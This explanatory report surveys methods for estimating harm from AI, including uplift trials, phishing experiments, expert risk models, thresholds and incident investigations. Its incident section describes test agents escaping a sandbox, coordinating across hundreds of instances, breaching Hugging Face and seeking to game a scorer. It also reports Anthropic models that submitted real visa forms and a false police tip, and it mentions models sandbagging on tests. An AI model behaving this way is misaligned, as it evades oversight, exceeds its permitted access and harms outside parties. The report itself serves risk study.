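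The study had no group that received emails written by people, so it cannot measure uplift. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), included such a group. In that experiment, 12% of recipients clicked on generic phishing emails, 54% on personalised emails by human experts and 54% on personalised emails that AI had produced without human help. Recipients were 4.5 times as likely to click on the AI emails as on the generic ones, but no more likely than on the experts' emails, so the uplift depends on what criminals would otherwise do. AI also took less time than the experts, so its main effect could be to let criminals send personalised emails to far more people.

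### What simulations can measure

In a simulation, researchers let an AI system act in an imitation of a real setting and record what it does. For example, they could build an accounts department with imaginary money and see whether an AI agent that pays invoices follows a fraudulent instruction. They can repeat the test thousands of times, try it on a new model within days, and study actions that would be too dangerous in reality.

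OpenAI's tests described earlier, which checked whether its models would cheat by breaking into the surrounding computer system, estimate how often a model begins a harmful action by itself. Uplift trials do not cover this link in the chain because a person decides what to attempt.

Simulations provide little direct evidence about the size of a harm. If an agent sends $50,000 to a simulated fraudster, the loss depends on how much money the designers put in the simulated account and whether they had the simulated bank stop the payment. The result is at best an estimate of potential severity. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that models can also deliberately perform below their ability in tests, so the rate of harmful actions in a simulation could differ from the rate in real use.

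A simulation must also be properly sealed off from the outside world. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a cybersecurity test.

The table compares what each design measures and what an analyst would still have to estimate.

| Design | Link covered | Outcome measured | Result | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology problems on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | Model's advice to a novice's answer | Accuracy | 4.16 times as high with AI | Practical work and every later step |
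| Written virology plans (Anthropic) | Model's advice to a plan | Score for the plan | 0.68 with AI, 0.27 without | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Model's advice to practical work | Completion of three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Obtaining materials, combining the tasks, intent and victims |
| Donation experiment (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Conversation to payment | Share of a £1 bonus donated | +21.3 points with AI, +6.6 with canvassers | Deception, larger sums and getting people to reply |
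| Phishing of older volunteers (Heiding and Lermen) | Email to click | People who clicked at least once | 11% | A baseline, later steps by the victim, the bank's checks and losses |
| Phishing with a human comparison (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*) | Email to click | Share who clicked | 54% for AI, 54% for experts, 12% for generic emails | Later steps by the victim, the bank's checks and losses |
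| Simulated opportunity to cheat (OpenAI) | Model's task to a harmful action | Share of tests with an attempted break-in | 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, none for GPT-6 Astra | Behaviour in real use, defences and victims |

### How many people a trial needs

Rare outcomes need large trials. Suppose a share p₁ of people succeed without AI and p₂ succeed with it. To have a 95% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

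n = 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detection because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. The table shows the formula's results for the 6.6% success rate in the laboratory trial and for a harder task that only 1% of people complete without AI.

| Success without AI | Uplift to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
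| 6.6% | 5 times | About 50 |
| 6.6% | 2 times | About 530 |
| 1% | 5 times | About 470 |
| 1% | 2 times | About 3,800 |

The laboratory trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold uplift, but would have needed about seven times as many people to detect a doubling reliably. A trial can get more information from fewer people by recording how far each person progresses, although partial progress is then a surrogate for success. To claim that a model is safe, researchers also need to show that the whole plausible range of uplift is below a limit they set in advance, which a statistically non-significant result alone doesn't establish.

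### Ethical limits

Researchers cannot let participants make a weapon or let a fraudster empty someone's savings account, so every experiment must stop before serious harm or replace the dangerous task with a safe one. Hong and colleagues used substitute tasks, had approval from an ethics board, and asked specialists in biosecurity and national security to assess the risks of publishing the results. Heiding and Lermen also had ethics approval. They told volunteers in advance that the study concerned emails but revealed the phishing only after a click. A fuller warning would have been more open but would have made the emails easier to spot.

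Secrecy can also protect the public while limiting outside checks. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data behind their results and 24 example conversations. They withheld the other conversations because the transcripts often contain personal data and someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

A substitute task is useful only if uplift on it predicts uplift on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and materials, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. In their worked example, they suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25. This is lenient, because a correlation of that size would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift. For the most dangerous tasks, researchers could not run the check and would have to rely on similarity alone.

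### Results that age quickly

Four leading AI models came out while the laboratory trial was running. One of the trial's researchers writes in a post for METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so he proposes running such trials about every six months and using benchmarks for the models released in between. This would work only if a company could still strengthen its safeguards after a trial found a problem, but a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it to their own computers.

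Results on phishing changed within about a year. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules. In the 2024 experiment, AI performed as well as human experts. The two experiments had different participants and emails, so part of the change may not be due to the models. Still, an analyst who kept using the 2023 figures would have assumed a human advantage that had probably disappeared.

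Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the prediction is worrying. This would be quick, but it would make benchmark scores a surrogate for uplift, and the relationship between the two could change as models or users improve. Estimating that relationship would also require many comparable trials, but most existing trials use different tasks and scoring methods.

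The results for people without AI should stay useful for longer. According to METR's post, experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do in a laboratory, and the internet group's results helped settle this. Later trials can use these results to decide how many people to recruit, but would still need their own group without AI, since new participants may differ in skill and online instructions may improve.

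## Expert estimates and quantitative risk models

Experiments can measure how many people click on a phishing email, but not how many criminals will take up phishing because AI has made it easier, or how much they will steal in a year. Incident records can't supply these numbers either, because criminals do not report their failed attempts. Anyone who wants a figure for total harm has to ask specialists to estimate the missing numbers. This is called expert elicitation if the specialists follow a structured procedure and give a range with each estimate.

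SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built a method around expert estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

### Six steps and four factors

The method has six steps:

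1. Choose scenarios that together represent much of the risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate a baseline for each factor, using attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model could help with each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change for models that reach different levels on those benchmarks.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of yearly harm.

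For deliberate misuse, the method uses four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

AI can affect each factor separately. It might draw new people into crime, save existing criminals time, or help them get past a defence or demand more money.

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In the cyber domain this gives about 560 combinations, so Murray and colleagues keep only those that are realistic, have often happened before and would probably change with AI. This favours familiar attacks, which they accept because they are looking only a year ahead, when entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total.

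They also had to decide how finely to divide each attack into steps. Small steps are easier to judge and show where a safeguard would help. But experts may picture different ways of carrying out each step, so their combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody would attempt.

The baseline comes from historical rates and incident reports, and an outside expert reviews it. To test the review, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and he might have missed smaller errors.

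### Questions about models that may not exist yet

SaferAI asks experts how much hypothetical AI models would help attackers, because estimates about a particular existing model would be out of date within months. It describes each hypothetical model by the hardest benchmark task the model can solve, meaning that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten on that task and on easier ones, and usually fails on harder ones. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step of an attack if it had full access to such a model.

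For the earlier example of invoice fraud, an expert's answers about one link might look like this:

| Hardest task the model can do | Share of fraudulent emails that clerks believe |
|---|---|
| None of them (baseline) | 5% |
| Write a polite reminder about an invoice | 6% |
| Imitate a supplier's style from old emails | 10% |
| Keep up a convincing correspondence for a week | 15% |

An analyst can test a new model on these tasks and read the probability from the table, interpolating if the model falls between two levels. The capability score then becomes the input to a harm chain instead of a substitute for one. The table's accuracy still depends on the expert's judgement, and real models do not always solve tasks in order of difficulty.

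The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. The group then discusses its disagreements, with help from people who have a strong record in forecasting. Afterward, each expert revises their answers privately, and the analysts combine them.

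Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. One scenario in the cyber study had ten factors and five levels of ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. To save time, Murray and colleagues skipped steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI could not raise those probabilities much.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose 40 gangs each send 25,000 fraudulent invoice emails a year. At the rates used earlier for the spam filter, the clerk, the phone call and the bank, the probability of a theft without AI is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.002 per email. If the gangs use a model that can imitate a supplier's style, clerks believe twice as many emails, so the probability rises to 0.004. The experts also expect ten new gangs and more emails from each gang.

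| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 40 | 50 | × 1.25 | 16% |
| Emails per gang | 25,000 | 40,000 | × 1.6 | 34% |
| Probability of theft per email | 0.002 | 0.004 | × 2 | 50% |
| Loss per theft | $50,000 | $50,000 | × 1 | 0% |
| Total loss a year | $100 million | $400 million | × 4 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms because the factors multiply. The share for the probability of theft is log 2 / log 4, or half. The cyber study divides its increases in the same way. An experiment on how persuasive the emails are would measure only the third row and miss half of the increase.

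The table uses best guesses, but the method uses the whole range. For quantities such as the number of emails, it fits a PERT distribution, a curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert thinks 40,000 emails per gang is most likely, with a low of 20,000 and a high of 120,000, the average is (20,000 + 4 × 40,000 + 120,000) / 6 = 50,000. The expected loss is then $500 million instead of $400 million, even though the most likely value is still 40,000. In the study, the analysts adjust *a* and *b* until the curve matches the expert's stated confidence, rather than simply using the expert's two limits. For probabilities, the method uses a beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1.

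A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions. Each draw takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose a cautious expert thinks AI will double the number of emails and make each 1.5 times as likely to succeed, which triples the loss. An alarmed expert thinks the two factors will rise fourfold and threefold, which multiplies the loss by 12. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average multiplier of 7.5, while averaging each factor first gives 3 × 2.25 = 6.75.

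The result is a statement such as "if a model passes this test, we are 90% confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". A regulator could compare this estimate with a limit on acceptable risk, which is not possible with a benchmark score.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The cyber study covers nine scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. Two cover ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and two cover attacks on small and large infrastructure sites. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 based on real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

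They compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The "state of the art" level was that of October 2025, when the best models solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks in the results they used. The "saturated" level was that of a model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's results, described earlier, are well beyond the 2025 level, so the results for the saturated level are probably now more relevant.

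Expected yearly losses with 2025's AI were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses from phishing by hobbyists increased most. This fits the earlier phishing experiment, because hobbyists have the most to gain from expert-quality emails. But neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the phishing estimates rely on a guess about how software skills relate to persuasive ability. The estimates rose again at the saturated level.

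Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The estimators said this was because AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues think part of the fall comes from the shape of the ranges. For example, suppose the baseline for a factor is most likely 10, with limits of 5 and 60. Its average is (5 + 4 × 10 + 60) / 6 = 17.5. If the estimate with AI is most likely 12, with limits of 8 and 16, its average is 12. The most likely value rose by 20%, but the average fell by 31% because the second range has no long upper tail. The lower expected losses are therefore weak evidence that AI makes spies less dangerous.

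None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and the one that mattered most in one scenario could matter little in another or even lower the total. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, because the estimators expected attackers to worry about detection and to lack the infrastructure for more attacks. The steps of an attack where AI helped most also varied, but they tended to be getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

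Uncertainty about total harm generally increased with the AI's ability. All four factors contributed about equally to this uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not have narrowed the result much. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while nobody knows the upper limit on the number of attackers. In the one scenario that people estimated, the average increase in expected loss was above the middle half of the results, so a few very high estimates had a large effect on the average.

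The study also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI model, although safeguards may stop some of them. If only a quarter of the gangs in the fraud example could get past the safeguards, the extra loss might be about $75 million instead of $300 million. The study leaves out new defences, so its estimates are too high if defenders respond. But they could be too low because experts estimated average damage, which is likely to miss rare but enormous losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

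### People and language models as estimators

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and the nine who agreed estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the study used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values. The finding that losses rise in seven of the nine scenarios is therefore based mostly on a language model's estimates.

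In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so if its figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human figure, its total would be one-eighth as large. In the study, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

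This difference matters for the finding that attempts per attacker are never the main driver, because the language model tends to give low estimates for quantities such as the number of attempts. The phishing experiments suggested that saving criminals' time could be one of AI's largest effects, and the study's main estimator seems weakest on this effect. People might rank the factors differently in the other eight scenarios.

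The language model also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI than from a less capable one, although the more capable one could by definition do everything the other could. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38.

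Language models produce estimates quickly and cheaply, while people with expertise in both AI and a field such as virology are scarce and may need a month of part-time work to complete a single scenario. But using AI to estimate the risks of AI can be circular. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the estimator and the model whose Cybench score defined the state of the art. Jackson and colleagues warn that as models become more capable and more aware of how people are assessing them, their estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. They recommend combining language models with human experts. They also expect policymakers to trust an automated estimate less than an equally accurate human one.

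### The cost of an attack

Google DeepMind instead estimates how much AI reduces the resources an attack requires. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that complex attacks have been rare partly because some stages take experts months. If AI greatly reduces that work, many more people could carry out such attacks.

Their method has four steps. They first drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks to assemble a "basket" of seven typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most resources. Murray and colleagues report that the cut-off was 10% of an attack's total resources. The third step is to design tests that resemble each bottleneck, and the fourth is to run them and combine the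 savings into one score.

Suppose a fraud gang needs 100 hours to prepare a campaign: 50 to find out who supplies the target firm, 45 to write the emails and 5 to send them. If AI reduces the writing to 5 hours, the campaign takes 60 hours, and the gang can run about 1.7 times as many campaigns in the same time. If AI instead sent the emails instantly, the gang would save only 5 hours. Even a perfect score on a test of sending emails would therefore show little about the threat.

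However, something other than the attacker's bottleneck may limit the harm. In the earlier example, firms' phone calls limited the losses, but the gang's 100 hours don't include those calls. Murray and colleagues also point out that adding up an attacker's time, money and knowledge requires converting them into one unit, while a probability always has the same meaning. They see the two methods as complementary, and estimates of the resources an attack requires could help forecast the number of attempts.

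Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges, and it solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them major new abilities. That was reasonable in early 2025, but the results for Astra show how quickly such conclusions can become outdated.

### Thresholds based on probabilities

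*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson and five co-authors, reviews the capability thresholds that AI companies use. Many use undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and often leave unclear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Some are more precise. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, and xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of a twofold saving in an operator's time, but OpenAI later removed that threshold.

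The paper mainly objects that a yes-or-no threshold treats a model just below the line as safe and a model just above it as dangerous. It recommends using Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) to estimate how likely a model is to cause an unacceptable amount of harm. Analysts can then update the estimate when they get new evidence.

Suppose a regulator will not allow a release if there is more than a 5% chance that the model will add over $1 billion a year to cyber losses. Experts begin with a 2% chance. The model then passes a difficult test, which they think 80% of such harmful models would pass, but only 20% of others. The new probability is:

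(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.075

The model's 7.5% probability of causing the harm is over the limit. The developer then adds safeguards, and outside testers fail to break them. If this result is half as likely for a model that would cause the harm as for one that would not, the probability falls to about 3.9%, and the regulator can allow the release. A threshold based on the test alone would have led to the same decision before and after the safeguards were added.

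SaferAI also combines its estimates in a Bayesian network, so the two approaches differ mainly in their inputs. SaferAI describes a few attacks in detail and estimates the losses from each. The threshold approach models the broader factors that could push a system over a limit, including defences, and gives the probability of crossing it. That probability is more useful for a decision about release, but the network needs an estimate for every link between its factors. The 80% and 20% above would have to come from experts, and if the experts had said 40% and 20%, the test would have raised the probability to only 3.9%. According to the paper, early networks are therefore likely to be small and cover only the most important thresholds.

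### From a test result to expected deaths

Similar reasoning can show how well a model would have to do on a test before its developer should worry. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti (2025) on bioterrorism, which starts from hypothetical results, such as AI raising the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Righetti then estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a single terrorist. He and John Halstead have done similar work on AI-enabled computer worms, programs that spread by themselves.

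Multiplying the change in probability by the average number of deaths gives the change in expected deaths. In an invented example, if the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and an epidemic killed a million people on average, expected deaths would rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year. Nobody would die in almost every year, so recorded deaths could not show for a long time whether the estimate was right.

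The 10-point increase is a useful benchmark for the laboratory trial described earlier. A rough 95% interval for AI's effect on the share of novices who completed the core tasks runs from a 10-point decrease to a 7-point increase. The mid-2025 models therefore probably raised that share by less than 10 points, though a smaller increase could still matter.

Estimating deaths from people's ability to cause harm still depends on judgement. Far more people could learn to carry out an attack than would want to, and no laboratory trial measures how many would try. An expert who believes that one capable person in a million would attempt an attack will predict ten times as many attempts as an expert who believes that one in ten million would.

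### Four objections and the replies to them

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed the problems of modelling AI risk. The report's authors include people who developed the SaferAI method, the threshold approach and the adapted nuclear method described earlier, so much of the criticism comes from people who want these models to succeed.

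Their first concern is the assumption of independence discussed earlier. SaferAI's method, for example, does not link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although more people will presumably try an attack that works. In the fraud example, suppose there is an equal chance of 70 gangs with a success rate of 0.006 per email or 30 gangs with a success rate of 0.002. The averages are still 50 gangs and 0.004, but the expected loss rises from $400 million to $480 million. An error in testing could have a larger effect, because if testers failed to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model hid them, the risk estimate for every scenario based on those tests would be too low.

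SaferAI's method already allows for some dependence, because experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded and use the same hypothetical AI throughout. Jackson and colleagues also note that each extra link between factors needs its own estimate, which may add more uncertainty than it removes. This is a good reason to keep models small, but not to treat the remaining factors as unrelated.

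A second objection is false precision. Participants in the workshop doubted that very detailed models are worthwhile when the data are poor, because small changes in weak assumptions can change the result. As noted earlier, though, several models can agree on the best safeguard even if their totals differ. Murray and colleagues add that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with words like "significant". These replies support using the models to choose between safeguards, but a regulator with a fixed limit on risk needs the total to be roughly right.

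The third problem is that the baseline without AI is disappearing. SaferAI's baseline mostly uses attacks from the two or three years before the study, when criminals used AI less. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, there will soon be no comparable group of attackers without it to observe. Jackson and colleagues suggest that uplift trials, in which researchers can still ask some participants to work without AI, may become the only way to measure the difference AI makes. These trials can provide a baseline for a task, but not for the number of criminals or how often they attack.

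Companies sometimes avoid this problem by comparing a new model with older models instead of with people who have no AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this can make growing danger look acceptable. If five successive models each add 20% to the expected harm, each increase looks small, but together they multiply the harm by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Keeping the original baseline prevents this, although that baseline will become less realistic as defences and criminals' habits change.

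The fourth objection is that there is very little data for checking the forecasts.

### Have the predictions come true?

No published study appears to have compared an AI risk model's prediction with losses recorded afterwards. Jackson and colleagues say the field lacks this kind of validation, while insurers can check flood models against records of floods. The catastrophes that many AI risk models describe have never happened. Cyberattacks are common, but victims often keep them secret, and estimates of the damage differ widely between sources. If two estimates of last year's losses differ by a factor of three, they cannot show whether AI has doubled those losses.

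Even good records would be hard to interpret. Suppose the fraud model predicts a fourfold increase in losses, but they only double. The experts may have overestimated the AI, fewer gangs may have used it, or firms may have started making more phone calls. Checking each factor separately would help. If spam filters recorded as many extra emails as the model predicted, the error would probably be in a later step.

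Murray and colleagues have made one prediction that others could check. One of their models predicts a substantial increase in double extortion attacks per ransomware gang, in which criminals lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them, once AI can solve all of BountyBench. They expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. But AI and crime are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to show that AI caused the increase. The cyber study also notes that Cl0p, a gang known for double extortion, increasingly steals files without locking them. If other gangs did the same, double extortion could become rarer even while AI was helping criminals.

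Checking one link at a time is easier. SaferAI plans to publish predictions for uplift trials before the trials take place, and Jackson and colleagues recommend designing experiments for this purpose. In the laboratory trial, the researchers had planned for success rates about three times the actual rate in the internet group and eight times the actual rate in the AI group. A risk model that used those figures for that link would have greatly overestimated how many novices could do the work, with or without AI.

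## Investigations of single incidents

A risk model has to estimate every link of a harm chain in advance, while someone investigating an incident can find out what happened. But investigators often have good evidence about only one end of the chain. Sometimes logs show what an AI system did hour by hour, but it is unclear whether anyone was badly harmed. In other cases, a person has died, and people dispute whether the AI contributed.

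### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

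METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examines why the agents did this. Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that received one often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the test's automated scorer, which they believed would check how they obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

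The table uses OpenAI's account to follow the barriers that stood between the agents and serious damage.

| Date | Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | Isolation during training | Agents left each other notes in a shared store of software packages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed. |
| 27 June | Monitoring | An alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the store. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
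| 5–7 July | Repairs | After the store crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. It blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing. |
| 8–9 July | Isolation after the repairs | Agents found another flaw and reached the internet again. |
| 10–11 July | Hugging Face's outer defences | Agents got in with users' login credentials that were exposed online and through flaws in Hugging Face's systems. |
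| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's internal limits | Agents ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories. |
| 13 July | Steps before a software release | An agent changed private source code, but the change never went into use. |

METR found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended together. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI prompted its staff to start their own investigation. They connected this activity to the intrusion the next day, when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI's containment measures therefore came too late to limit the damage at Hugging Face.

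The known damage is modest compared with the access the agents had. They took private data and code, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". These views are compatible because the warning is about what similar agents might do. An attacker who wanted to cause damage might have used the same access to delete data or tamper with software that other people rely on.

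A near miss also occurred inside OpenAI, where agents replaced a trusted file with one they controlled. Any test machine that loaded the replacement would have run the agents' instructions, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had loaded it.

### Forms sent to real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models had acted on real websites during tests. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, these cases included 20 applications for US visas. All were incomplete, so the State Department did not process them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice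 form, but when that failed to load, it found and submitted the real one.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police website flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the department's crime centre. Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in or share personal information, but did not tell it to avoid forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

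Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal, which seems right about their actual severity. But the barriers that prevented harm were mostly not Anthropic's. A spam filter stopped the tip, and the visa applications failed because the model left them unfinished. A more capable model might have completed the forms, and an official would then have had to deal with them.

Whether the visa applications count as an incident depends on the definition. Nobody has reported any harm from them, so under the OECD's definitions they are at most a hazard. Hoefer describes new US federal guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. An event can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the company.

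### A death with a disputed cause

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. She also sued its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February.

Garcia alleged that Character Technologies designed its chatbots to seem human and keep users talking, and offered them to children without adequate safeguards. Her son began using the platform in 2023. She alleged that he became dependent on it, withdrew from other activities and exchanged romantic and sexual messages with a chatbot based on a television character. According to the complaint, he told this chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and shortly before he died it encouraged him to come to it.

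The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, and that its app was not a product under liability law. Google argued that it had not designed or run the app. Character Technologies also said publicly that the boy had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies to make them more explicit.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She was not prepared to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also accepted that the app could be a product in claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026, the parties told the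 court that they had agreed to settle, which left the question of causation undecided.

The severity of the outcome is certain in this case. Chat logs could show what the chatbot wrote, and medical or school records could show how the boy changed. But no record can show what he would have done without the chatbot, which we would need to know to establish harm under a counterfactual definition.

Research on many users could help estimate how many deaths chatbots caused, but it could not identify which ones. Suppose a study found 14 suicides in a group of heavy chatbot users, when researchers would have expected 10 without chatbots. If chatbots prevented no deaths in the group, they caused 4 of the 14, so the chance that they caused any particular death is 4/14, or 29%. US civil courts usually ask whether a cause is more likely than not, so on these figures alone all 14 families would lose.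 If the study had found 25 deaths instead, the chance would be 15/25, or 60%, and all 25 families could win, although 10 of the deaths would have happened anyway.

Someone estimating severity can record a death and, separately, a 29% chance that the chatbot caused it, rather than attributing the death to the chatbot entirely or not at all. Evidence about the individual, such as a chat in which the chatbot encouraged suicide, could then raise or lower that percentage.

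### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

An event with no victim can still be rated by how close it came to causing harm. The NRC has done this since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations:

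- If something happened that disturbed the plant, such as a power cut, the analyst calculates the probability that it would have led to core damage.
- If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

Suppose a broken pump raises the frequency of core damage from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and nobody repairs it for three months. The probability of core damage over those months rises by 4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.25 = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

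The analyst adjusts a risk model of the plant to match the event, counting failed equipment as failed and leaving equipment that worked with its usual chance of failing. The analyst then considers whether the staff could have repaired anything in time, and tests how much the result depends on uncertain assumptions. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor. NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* lists the cut-offs and the colours that inspectors use for the same ranges.

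| Probability of core damage | Category | Inspectors' colour |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |

The cut-off for a precursor can be higher for events that disturb a plant, so that analysts don't spend time on routine shutdowns. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million, below the plant's cut-off of 18 in a million, so it was not a precursor.

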